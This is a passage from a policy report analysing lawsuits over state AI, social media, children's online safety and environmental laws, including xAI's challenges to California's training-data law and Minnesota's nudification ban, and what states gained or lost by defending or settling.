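Free-speech lawyers disagree about mandatory transparency. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often litigates against government limits on speech, sided with California. In its brief, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that large developers control what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws can end that control. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has argued against mandatory transparency for social media companies, saying that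 enforcing it lets officials second-guess editorial decisions. His argument applies to AI only if training and tuning a model resemble editing, as xAI claims.

Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief for California, told Transformer in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that he thought the courts would probably favor the state. But even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis to sue over other disclosure laws and delay them.

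### No challenge so far

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court as of early December 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in July that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, and no suit by a company or trade association has come to light since.

New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027, so companies could still sue before enforcement begins. California offers better evidence because SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect on the same day, and xAI sued only over AB 2013. AB 2013 covers training data, which may be a valuable secret, whereas SB 53 largely requires what the major developers were already doing. A company that already publishes a safety framework would struggle to show that publishing one causes it irreparable harm.

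The lack of lawsuits does not show that legislators had nothing to fear from a stronger law, because there would also be no lawsuits if they had weakened the law enough to prevent them. Companies had more reason to fight SB 1047, which included a release ban and large penalties, but nobody knows whether they would have sued.

### Why Illinois went further

Illinois copied most of California's law and added the kind of audit that California had dropped. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted safety documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

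The threat of litigation was greater when Illinois legislators adopted this duty than when California legislators removed it. By the spring of 2026, the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado. If fear of lawsuits had been the main reason California removed the duty, Illinois should have been more reluctant to adopt it. That June, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that some states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

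Support from developers was probably decisive. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, backed the Illinois bill along with Anthropic. An OpenAI representative told a state senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could together set a "de facto national direction" (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Companies that have endorsed a law are unlikely to sue over it, and their support makes it harder for competitors to call it unworkable. TechNet, which had opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, but the Illinois bill still became law.

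Bipartisan support also helped the bill. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Most Illinois Republicans ignored the federal pressure, which makes it less clear that such pressure works mainly through party loyalty. But Republicans are a small minority in the Illinois legislature and could not have stopped the bill, so the White House had less to gain from pressing them than from pressing Republican leaders in Utah.

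A softer federal position is a weaker explanation for the audits in the bill. TechNet testified against them on May 20, 2026, before Trump issued his order on the risks of frontier AI on June 2. The order therefore cannot be why legislators included the audits, though it may have made it easier for Governor JB Pritzker to sign the bill on July 6.

Illinois also risked little by adding a stronger duty. Suppose the narrow law in the earlier worked example is worth 60 and the stronger duty would add 40. If a court could strike down the added duty and leave the rest in force, the law with the duty is worth 60 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 40 − 5 = 77.4, rather than 60 without it. Adding the duty is worthwhile if its chance of surviving is above about 16%. By the same logic, California could have kept its audits and let a court decide, which is another reason to attribute that cut to lobbying.

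Illinois's audit requirement could still draw a lawsuit, and Wilson Sonsini thinks it may make the state's law more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two. The GW Regulatory Studies Center has argued that many developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so the audits could also have effects well beyond Illinois. A successful suit might discourage other states from requiring audits. Michigan and Massachusetts are among those with similar frontier bills (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*).

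Even so, Illinois did not return to the approach of SB 1047. Its auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan can still pass. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that he wanted outside experts to judge whether models are ready for release. No state has enacted such a requirement. The text that Hochul signed in New York in December 2025 banned the release of dangerous models, but amendments in March 2026 removed the ban. Fear of litigation may have kept such provisions out of the Illinois bill, but if nobody proposed them, there are no drafts or memos that could confirm it.

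## What happened when states defended their AI laws in court?

Nobody appears to have challenged a frontier AI safety law in court, so the best evidence of how a state would fare defending one comes from other AI laws. Since 2024, Minnesota and California have defended at least five of these in federal court. By early December 2026, judges had stopped the states from enforcing three of the five, at least against the plaintiffs.

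### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's House File 1606 bars companies from letting people use AI to "nudify" someone. That means altering a picture of an identifiable person so that it realistically shows an intimate body part not visible in the original. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Legislators passed the ban 197 to 1, and the governor signed it on May 7, 2026, to take effect on August 1.

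xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool creates and edits images, sued on July 27. It objected that the ban imposes strict liability, so a company is liable whenever a user manages to make a covered image, even if the company forbids such images and tries to block them. It also argued that the ban covers harmless pictures. One of its examples, according to Gizmodo, was an AI image of two politicians, JB Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

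Judge Donovan Frank told the two sides to discuss keeping things as they were until he could hear the case on a normal schedule. Similar talks in Colorado had produced a non-enforcement agreement. Frank noted in his July 31 ruling that the Minnesota parties could not agree (Frank (2026), in *Order*), and the ban took effect the next day. Unlike his counterpart in Colorado, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, supported his state's law. Almost every legislator had voted for it, and Ellison said he was "extremely proud" to defend it.

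The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on August 18, the day before the hearing. It argued that Minnesota's ban went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no side on the injunction (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department had joined the Colorado case as a party by a route that requires an equal protection claim, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free speech claims in the Minnesota case.

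### Why delay decided the first round

Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, noting both times that xAI had taken almost three months to sue. In the September ruling he wrote that this delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm," as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest and the balance of harms favored the state "steeply."

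The state's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) compared X.AI's challenge with those to Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which the legislature passed in the same session and with the same effective date as the law X.AI challenged. Opponents of the ban filed three lawsuits by June 3, early enough for a judge to rule in July.

The state also argued that xAI risked only a small financial loss, because the company had admitted that it could switch off the image-editing feature selectively. A weakness of that argument is that the state is immune from damages, so xAI could not recover its losses.

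The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, requires proof of irreparable harm even when a free speech claim is strong. Earlier in 2026, in Maixner v. Eidsness, it reversed an injunction in a free speech case only because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm instead of examining it. That requirement let Frank rule against xAI without deciding whether the ban violated the First Amendment.

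Minnesota argues that Grok Imagine is a tool and that offering it is conduct, not speech by xAI. If courts agree, states could regulate the features of AI products with far less First Amendment risk. xAI argues that the ban restricts images because of their content, which would trigger strict scrutiny. The appeal may also settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable for what its users make (Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*).

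In defending the law, the state interpreted it more narrowly than legislators had written it. Its brief said that the ban exempts parody and satire because no reasonable person would take them for real, and that people can still make such images with skilled manual editing. But the state maintained that the ban covers an AI image that puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo. Courts must consider narrowing interpretations when a suit challenges a whole law, so they help the state win.

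### The appeal

On September 9, Frank also refused to block the ban during xAI's appeal, according to *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (Miller, 2026). On October 2, the Eighth Circuit blocked it for the duration of the appeal, in a single sentence without reasons. Appeals courts usually weigh a company's chance of winning before granting such an order, so the judges probably saw some merit in xAI's case. The order does not show whether they doubted the ban itself or only Frank's finding about the delay. The court does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December.

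The order may also protect only xAI. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court had put the law on hold, but xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself. If the Eighth Circuit granted no more than that, other companies still have to obey the ban. An order against the attorney general also would not normally stop victims from suing.

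The ban had an effect during the two months it was fully in force. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in the state before the September ruling.

### California's training-data law

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has survived longer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, but xAI did not sue until three days before it took effect in January 2026.

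Besides its free speech claim, xAI argued that the law was too vague and that it took the company's property, its trade secrets, without compensation. In its complaint, quoted by IAPP, xAI called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," because a secret loses its value once competitors can read it.

To win on that point, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret. Judge Jesus Bernal found the claim too abstract, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In his March 2026 order refusing an injunction, he complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company can describe a secret to the court more precisely, but it may then reveal more of it.

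The law's wording made xAI's claim harder to prove. It calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets, and a general description is less likely to reveal a secret than a detailed list. But California did not promise that a general description would be enough for xAI. It declined to rule out enforcement against the company, and Bernal held that this gave xAI standing to sue. Colorado avoided an early ruling by giving up enforcement for a time, while California had to defend its law to keep the option of telling a developer that its summary was not detailed enough.

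xAI's appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in July, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported the state on behalf of the group and 28 scholars and civil society organizations. The court does not appear to have ruled since. Developers have had to comply since January 1.

### Election deepfakes in two states

California lost both cases it fought over election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video about candidates or voting. It had enacted two laws on them in September 2024. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive AI-generated election content and exempted satire only if its creator labeled it as manipulated. AB 2655 required large platforms to take down or label such content when users reported it.

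Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, challenged the laws in Kohls v. Bonta. Other creators and platforms, including Elon Musk's X, also challenged them. Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, within weeks of its signing, and struck it down in August 2025. He held that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect elections and that it censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

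AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Mendez ruled that it preempted all of AB 2655, as the Daily Journal reported in *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The law professor Eric Goldman had written on his blog (2024), shortly after the bill became law, that Section 230 should preempt it.

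After these two defeats, a legislature could try to save a law like AB 2839 by covering fewer kinds of speech or no longer requiring labels on satire. But redrafting is unlikely to save a law like AB 2655 if the new version still makes platforms liable for users' posts, because only Congress can change Section 230.

Neither law has a known replacement. California appealed the AB 2655 ruling in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. A narrower California law, which requires candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in ads, stayed in force when Mendez issued his first injunction (Los Angeles Times (2024)).

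Kohls has had much less success against a 2023 Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread some election deepfakes, which he challenged with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld the denial of an injunction, partly because Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for one (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). X also sued over the law, but in December 2025 a judge denied its early request for a ruling in its favor because X had not shown standing (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*).

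### Comparing the cases

| Law | What it does | When challengers sued | Main grounds | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, nudification (2026) | Bans a product feature | Five days before it took effect | Free speech | Trial judge refused an injunction; appeals court granted one during the appeal |
| California, AB 2013 (2024) | Requires disclosure by developers | Three days before it took effect | Free speech, taking of trade secrets, vagueness | Trial judge refused an injunction; appeal pending |
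| California, AB 2839 (2024) | Restricts what people may post | Within weeks of signing | Free speech | Blocked, then struck down |
| California, AB 2655 (2024) | Makes platforms police users' posts | Within months of signing | Section 230, free speech | Struck down under Section 230; appeal pending |
| Minnesota, election deepfakes (2023) | Makes sharing some deepfakes a crime | 16 months after it passed | Free speech | Trial and appeals courts refused an injunction |

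Timing seems to matter a great deal. Both of Minnesota's wins before trial judges rested on the challengers' delay, while the quickest challenge, to AB 2839, produced an injunction almost immediately. But xAI sued over AB 2013 about 15 months after its signing, and Judge Bernal denied an injunction because its claims were weak, not because it had waited. Companies can also easily avoid delay, so the next one to challenge a Minnesota law will probably file soon after the governor signs it.

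The other clear difference is the type of rule. The laws that judges struck down dealt directly with political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly, or with users' posts, which Section 230 covers. A state has more arguments for defending a rule about what a company must disclose or which features it may offer. That is mildly encouraging for frontier laws, which rely on disclosure, though both appeals that could settle the point are undecided.

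### What a state gains by defending

A state that defends its law in court may be able to enforce it while the case is pending. In the earlier worked example, removing the delay was enough to make defending the better choice. California has been able to enforce AB 2013 for eleven months, but Minnesota could enforce its law for only two. A state therefore cannot assume that a trial judge's ruling allowing enforcement will last.

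When a state defends its law, the challenger also has to produce evidence, some of which helps the state. xAI acknowledged that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of others without their consent. It also disclosed that during 2026 it had sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 70,000 reports. The state used that figure to argue that xAI had not shown how much lawful content the ban would affect.

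A state that loses in court can still learn how to fix its law if the judge explains the decision. If the Eighth Circuit objects only to strict liability, Minnesota could pass its ban again and require proof that the company knew what its tool was doing. Colorado's agreement with xAI gave legislators no such guidance.

But a state that loses may have to pay the challengers' legal fees. California defended AB 2839 for almost eleven months after the injunction and then lost a final judgment. Under Lackey v. Stinnie, it might have avoided those fees by repealing the law before the judgment.

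### Why there is no general success rate

How well the states did depends heavily on what one counts. Trial judges ruled on preliminary injunctions against four of the five laws and refused them for three. States can currently enforce two of the five against the people who challenged them. They have lost both cases that reached a final judgment in the trial court. The count also depends on the date, since the nudification ban would have been a success in September but a failure in October.

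These five laws are too few to show how state AI laws generally fare in court, and they aren't typical. Challengers choose which laws to attack, when and in which state, and they tend to pick laws that look vulnerable or hurt them most. Companies controlled by Musk have challenged four of the five, so the results partly reflect his legal strategy and willingness to sue late.

States also choose which laws to defend. An attorney general who doubts a law can agree not to enforce it, as Colorado's did, and that case is then not counted here. The counted cases make state AI laws look stronger than they are if the weakest laws drop out this way, and weaker if challengers mostly ignore the strongest laws. It is impossible to tell from these five cases which effect is larger, so a legislator deciding whether to keep a contested provision would do better to study the rulings on the most similar law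 than to rely on an average.

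## What happened when technology companies sued over privacy and children's online safety laws?

Technology companies were suing over state internet laws years before Colorado passed its AI Act, so some of these disputes have lasted long enough to show what a state gains or loses by conceding. The suits involve companies and arguments familiar from the AI cases. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Elon Musk's X, has brought many of them, arguing mostly that the laws violate free speech rights, are too vague, or are preempted by federal law.

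### Utah's replacement law

In March 2023, Utah Governor Spencer Cox signed two laws restricting minors' use of social media, effective March 1, 2024. NetChoice sued on December 18, 2023. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, filed a second suit in January for several social media users.

The court scheduled a February 12 hearing on NetChoice's request for an injunction. Legislators then moved the law's effective date to October 1. State Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the delay, said he wanted to give the court "reason enough to pause litigation," according to KSL's *Amid legal challenges, Utah's unique social media laws may change. Here's how*. The state's lawyers asked the court to cancel the hearing, saying that legislators would probably repeal and replace the law that session. The court agreed, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2024).

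In March 2024, Cox signed the replacement laws, the Utah Legislature's *Social Media Regulation Amendments* (2024) and a companion bill. They dropped many of the duties listed in MediaPost's *Utah May 'Repeal And Replace' Social Media Restrictions* and greatly reduced the penalties described in Dorsey's *New Utah Social Media Laws*.

| Provision | 2023 laws | 2024 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Everyone in Utah with an account | The same, with a 95% accuracy standard |
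| Parental consent to have an account | Required under 18 | Dropped |
| Parents' access to a child's posts and messages | Full | Dropped; minors can choose to turn on supervision tools |
| Overnight block | 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m., unless a parent lifts it | Dropped |
| Advertising to minors | Banned | Allowed |
| Autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications | Penalties for designs that caused addiction | Banned on minors' accounts |
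| Private lawsuits | For any violation | Only for mental health harm linked to algorithmic feeds |
| Main state penalty | $250,000 per harmful practice or feature | $2,500 per violation |

The evidence that the suit caused the cuts is much stronger in Utah than in Colorado. Cullimore openly tied the delay to the litigation. The cuts also match the claims of NetChoice, which had complained that the state was controlling speech down to the hours when minors could go online. Bloomberg Law's *Utah Overhauls First-in-Nation Youth Social Media Restrictions* (2024) reported that legislators had considered how similar laws were faring in Arkansas and Ohio, where federal judges had blocked them. The main sponsor, State Senator Mike McKell, said he had always expected to revise the law, so some changes might have come without the suit.

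The sponsors thought the new language would hold up in court, according to the radio station KUER (2024). But NetChoice did not drop its case. In its *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2024), NetChoice argued that the legislature "did not fix the problem" and had added new ones, such as requiring parental consent before minors could share posts beyond a limited network.

In July 2024, Judge Robert Shelby sided with the state in part, ruling that Section 230 did not preempt the replacement law's bans on autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications. But on September 10, three weeks before the law was due to take effect, he blocked all of it.

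Shelby based his ruling on how the act defined the companies it covered. The act applied to sites that let users "interact socially," which he thought distinguished social speech from news, shopping or entertainment. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), he therefore treated the whole act as a content-based restriction and applied strict scrutiny, which the state could not satisfy. Every duty depended on that definition, so removing the most criticized duties had not helped. He dismissed the users' separate suit because they had not shown standing.

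Utah appealed, and the Tenth Circuit heard the case in November 2025. Judge Jerome Holmes told the state's lawyer that a site's function and its content "aren't binary," according to Missoula Current's *Utah urges court to reinstate social media law for minors*. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

The decision rule described earlier assumed that nobody would challenge the narrow law. If a company is certain to sue over it, delay and legal costs reduce its value from 60 to 0.8 × 60 − 5 = 43, even if the law is sure to survive. That is less than the 51 the state would get by defending the strong law. If the narrow law has the same 70% chance of surviving as the strong one, narrowing is the better choice only if the chance of a suit over the narrow law is below about 29%.

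McKell drew a similar conclusion. He said he would advise legislators in other states not to work with Meta, because "Meta is going to sue you" anyway (Dunphey, 2024, *Utah changed its social media laws to avoid constitutional issues*). If other legislators agree, companies that sue over compromises will find it harder to get new ones.

Utah may also have dropped its parental consent requirement too soon. In June 2026, a divided Sixth Circuit lifted the order blocking Ohio's law, which requires parental consent for children under 16 to open accounts, according to Law360's *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law*. In October, the Eleventh Circuit ruled against NetChoice over a Georgia law that also restricts access for children under 16 (Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026)). These rulings do not bind courts in Utah, and Utah's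 rule covered older teenagers too. But in 2024 Utah's legislators had only early trial court rulings to go by, and an appeals court has since overturned one of the two they considered.

### California's design code

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, signed in September 2022, covers online services that children are likely to use. It required companies to assess in writing how each service might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce those risks. Companies also had to estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The act also limited the use of children's data and banned "dark patterns," designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make.

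Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the act in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld her order against the risk assessments but sent most of the rest back for further review. When NetChoice renewed its challenge, the state agreed to pause enforcement temporarily, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Freeman issued a second injunction in March 2025.

The Ninth Circuit objected to the assessments for two reasons. First, companies had to give an opinion on whether content might harm children, not just report facts about their own products. Second, they had to plan how to reduce the risks they identified, which would push them to restrict lawful content that the state could not ban directly. NetChoice said in its statement on the ruling that this would turn companies into "roving censors." The court applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive ways to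 protect children. It ruled on the requirement as a whole because every covered company would face the same free speech problem.

The ruling did not prohibit all risk assessments. The state is less likely to lose in court if it requires a company to assess how it handles children's data, but not whether what children read or watch is harmful. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* emphasized that privacy rules unrelated to content often survive First Amendment challenges.

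On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted parts of the second injunction. It held that NetChoice had not shown that the act's coverage definition or age-estimation rule was unconstitutional on its face. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the court kept the block on the challenged data restrictions and the dark-patterns ban because they were probably too vague, with phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being.

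By then, California had spent more than three years defending the act. Holland & Knight warned that the state might agree to pause enforcement again if NetChoice renewed its challenge. The state did better with its 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, which the Ninth Circuit largely upheld in September 2025. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) sees the two decisions as guidance for legislators, though she also filed a brief supporting the design code.

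### How other states rewrote the code

Four other states have passed design codes since NetChoice sued California. The suits against California and Maryland did not seem to discourage legislators elsewhere, as Wilson Sonsini observed after Nebraska and Vermont passed their codes. But the suits did affect how legislators wrote the new laws.

| State | Signed | Main difference from California's code | NetChoice's suit over the code |
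|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 2024 | Assessments focus on data practices and design | February 2025 |
| Nebraska | May 2025 | At first covered only companies earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data | None known |
| Vermont | June 2025 | Focuses on design features, not content | November 2026 |
| South Carolina | February 2026 | Requires no risk assessment | Soon after signing |

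Vermont legislators anticipated a lawsuit when they wrote their age-appropriate design code. IAPP's *Nebraska, Vermont's Age Appropriate Design Codes look to bolster children's online safety* quotes State Representative Monique Priestley as saying that legislators had closely followed the California lawsuit and taken care to focus "not on content at all, but on safety features." Future of Privacy Forum's *Vermont and Nebraska* also describes both states as looking for a model that could survive in court.

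NetChoice sued Vermont anyway, about five weeks before the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It objects that the act requires "proportionate" age checks without defining the term or protecting companies that choose the wrong method (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). It also argues that companies would have to collect sensitive information from adults as well as children. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, predicts that NetChoice will lose because courts have repeatedly rejected such arguments (EPIC, *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code*).

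South Carolina was also sued over its code, even though the code avoided risk assessments. No judge had blocked it by June 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy* (2026). Maryland may have done worse. National Law Review reports that key duties in its code were on hold before they took effect.

Nebraska seems to be the only state that has not been sued over its design code. The code's revenue test could have excluded many platforms that rely on subscriptions or advertising, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AADC Comparison Chart Nebraska vs. Vermont* (2025). NetChoice's members may therefore have had little reason to challenge the code, and perhaps no standing. NetChoice was willing to sue Nebraska, since in May 2026 it challenged another Nebraska law, which covers minors' use of social media.

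Nebraska has since removed the revenue test through an amendment that took effect in July 2026. A state can pass a narrow law and expand it later, which may be easier than restoring a strong law after losing in court. This approach helps only if the expanded law survives legal challenges, and companies have had only a few months to bring them.

### The reports California gave up

California also passed AB 587 in 2022. It required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and to report twice a year to the attorney general on their content moderation. The reports had to cover how the companies defined categories such as racism, extremism and misinformation (Swift, 2025, *California won't enforce core of social media transparency law in X settlement*).

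X sued, and Judge William Shubb at first refused to block the law. He reasoned that a report about a controversial subject is not necessarily controversial itself (California Insider, *California and X Corp. Reach Settlement in First Amendment Dispute*), which supported using the lenient Zauderer test. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in September 2024, holding that reports on these categories were not commercial speech and applying strict scrutiny (Tech Policy Press).

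In February 2025, X and Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed to a consent judgment, which the court entered in March. The state accepted that the reporting provisions violated the First Amendment and agreed never to enforce them and to pay nearly $350,000 of X's legal fees. It kept other parts of the law, including the duty to publish terms of service.

In the AB 587 settlement, Bonta gave up provisions that an appeals court had already found probably unconstitutional, whereas Colorado's attorney general agreed to stop enforcing a law before any judge had assessed it. The settlement is therefore better evidence of the effect of a court ruling than of the effect of a threat to sue. California settled one day before the Supreme Court decided Lackey v. Stinnie, which might have let the state avoid paying X's legal fees by repealing the reporting requirement.

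The surviving duties under AB 587 may have little effect. Goldman called what was left of the law "basically a smoldering wreck" in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. He doubted the state would be eager to enforce it, since a company could respond by challenging the law as applied to its own conduct. Goldman has long opposed such laws, but his point about enforcement does not depend on whether they are good policy.

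### Two laws that survived unchanged

A state can agree to pause enforcement of a law without weakening its text. In 2018, California passed SB 822, a net neutrality law written by Scott Wiener, who later wrote the state's frontier AI safety law. SB 822 barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful content and from charging websites for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission had recently repealed similar national rules and declared that states could not adopt their own.

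The Justice Department sued California on September 30, 2018, the day Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 822, the state's net neutrality law. Industry groups brought their own suit. On October 26, California agreed not to enforce the law when it took effect in January, and in return the plaintiffs put their cases on hold. The agreement would last until the end of Mozilla v. FCC, a separate challenge to the FCC's repeal of federal net neutrality rules, according to National Law Review's *Net Neutrality Update* (2018). California still maintained in USTelecom's *Stipulation Regarding Temporary Stay of Litigation* (2018) that the FCC had no authority to override state laws.

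That position proved mostly right. In 2019, the appeals court in Mozilla upheld the federal repeal but struck down the commission's blanket ban on state rules. The Justice Department dropped its suit against California in February 2021, after Joe Biden became president. Later that month, Judge John Mendez denied the industry's request to block SB 822, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his decision in January 2022. The industry groups dropped their case that May (Symon, 2022, *Internet Service Providers Drop California Net Neutrality Lawsuit*).

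California delayed enforcement by a little over two years but kept the law that Brown had signed. The federal withdrawal helped, but it was probably not decisive, because the courts later rejected the industry's preemption argument too. The state's attorney general supported the law throughout, and the pause depended on a case that would end whether or not legislators changed anything. In Colorado, the attorney general wanted a different law and legislators were already working on a replacement, so the pause alone does not explain why the state ended up with a weaker law.

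Maine kept its 2019 broadband privacy law by defending it in court. The law requires internet providers to get customers' consent before using their browsing data for targeted advertising. Four industry groups sued in 2020, arguing that the law violated free speech because it restricted internet providers but not other online companies, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Carriers Withdraw Challenge To Maine Opt-In Privacy Law*. That year, Judge Lance Walker dismissed a claim that federal law preempted it.

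In 2022, the groups withdrew their suit after Walker expressed doubts about whether the industry's expert testimony was admissible. They agreed to reimburse the state for more than $55,000 in costs, according to *Office of the Attorney General Successfully Defends Internet Privacy Law* (Maine Attorney General's Office, 2022). A company that sues to pressure a state may not want to spend years proving its case. Maine's experience suggests that a state willing to keep litigating can sometimes outlast such a company, though Utah and California show that NetChoice rarely gives up so easily.

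### What carries over to AI

The net neutrality cases apply most directly to the federal campaign against state AI laws. The courts held that an agency generally cannot stop states from regulating a service that the agency itself has no power to regulate. States could make the same argument if the Federal Communications Commission adopts a national disclosure standard for AI developers.

Utah's loss suggests that a law's definitions can make it easier to challenge in court. Frontier AI safety laws define the companies they cover by computing power and revenue, which don't depend on what anyone says. Automated-decision laws usually define the systems they cover by the decisions those systems help make. Laws on companion chatbots are more vulnerable because legislators may define the chatbots by their ability to hold social or emotional conversations. A judge who followed Shelby's reasoning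 could treat that definition as a restriction based on content.

The rulings on California's risk assessments and AB 587 matter to any AI law that requires disclosure, including SB 53. But those rulings concerned requirements that companies disclose judgments about other people's speech. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon measures what a product can do, so a state has a stronger argument that the result is factual. Even in a broad law, a disclosure requirement may be vulnerable to a facial challenge, since the Ninth Circuit blocked California's assessments for every company at once.

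The children's safety laws were vulnerable in court largely because platforms select and display speech. Software that screens job applicants does not publish anything, so a duty to check it for discrimination is less likely to suppress lawful speech. Chatbots are harder to classify because they produce text. If courts accept xAI's free speech argument about Grok, the social media rulings will apply to many more AI laws.

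## How have lawsuits and settlements changed state environmental rules?

In 2002, carmakers persuaded a federal judge to stop California from enforcing a rule that required them to supply electric cars. The federal government sided with the carmakers, and California weakened the rule and settled. This is the closest historical match to what happened to Colorado's AI Act. California's regulators also explained in writing why they made each change.

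### California's electric car rule

In 1990, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, required the largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of the cars they produced for California in 1998, rising to 10% in 2003. Batteries stayed expensive, so CARB relaxed the rule several times. After changes in 2001, a large carmaker could meet most of its 10% quota with hybrids and very clean gasoline cars, as long as 2 of the 10 percentage points came from zero-emission vehicles, according to CARB's *The 2003 Amendments to the California Zero Emission Vehicle Program Regulations* (2004).

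CARB had added credits for hybrids to make its rule cheaper for carmakers to obey, and had based some of those credits on fuel economy. The federal government sets fuel economy standards under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and several car dealers sued in federal court in January 2002. Their best argument against the rule was that this law preempted the hybrid credits. General Motors had sued alone the year before, but a judge dismissed that case as premature, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Car Companies Team Up to Fight State's ZEV Rule* (2002).

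On June 11, 2002, Judge Robert Coyle barred California from enforcing the 2001 rule for 2003 and 2004 models. The state had argued that no carmaker had to build hybrids. Coyle replied that the other ways of complying cost so much more that the rule effectively required hybrids. He blocked all of the 2001 changes because he thought the hybrid provisions probably could not be separated from the rest.

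California appealed, but by July its regulators were saying they could adjust the rule to meet the legal objections, The New York Times (2002) reported. In October the Bush administration filed a brief supporting the carmakers. State officials and environmentalists called this a break with decades of federal support for California's clean air program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Calif. Overstepped Authority on ‘Clean’ Cars, U.S. Contends*. The brief came four months after the injunction, so it cannot have caused enforcement to stop, but it may have made the appeal look riskier.

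CARB's staff proposed a new rule in January 2003, a month before the appeals court heard the case. They still believed that California should win, but they thought that even a victory might not end the uncertainty, and that the program could not move forward until it ended. Under the decision rule described earlier, removing the delay was enough to make fighting the better choice. CARB's staff had good odds in court but still faced a long delay.

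The board approved a revised version in April. In August, both sides agreed to end the federal suit and two related state suits once the new rule was final. Until then, they proposed extending the injunction to 2005 models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Modifying Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*. Much like Colorado's non-enforcement agreement, the extension would have kept the old rule from applying while the state finished a new one.

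### What the lawsuit changed and what it did not

| Provision | 2001 rule | 2003 rule | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
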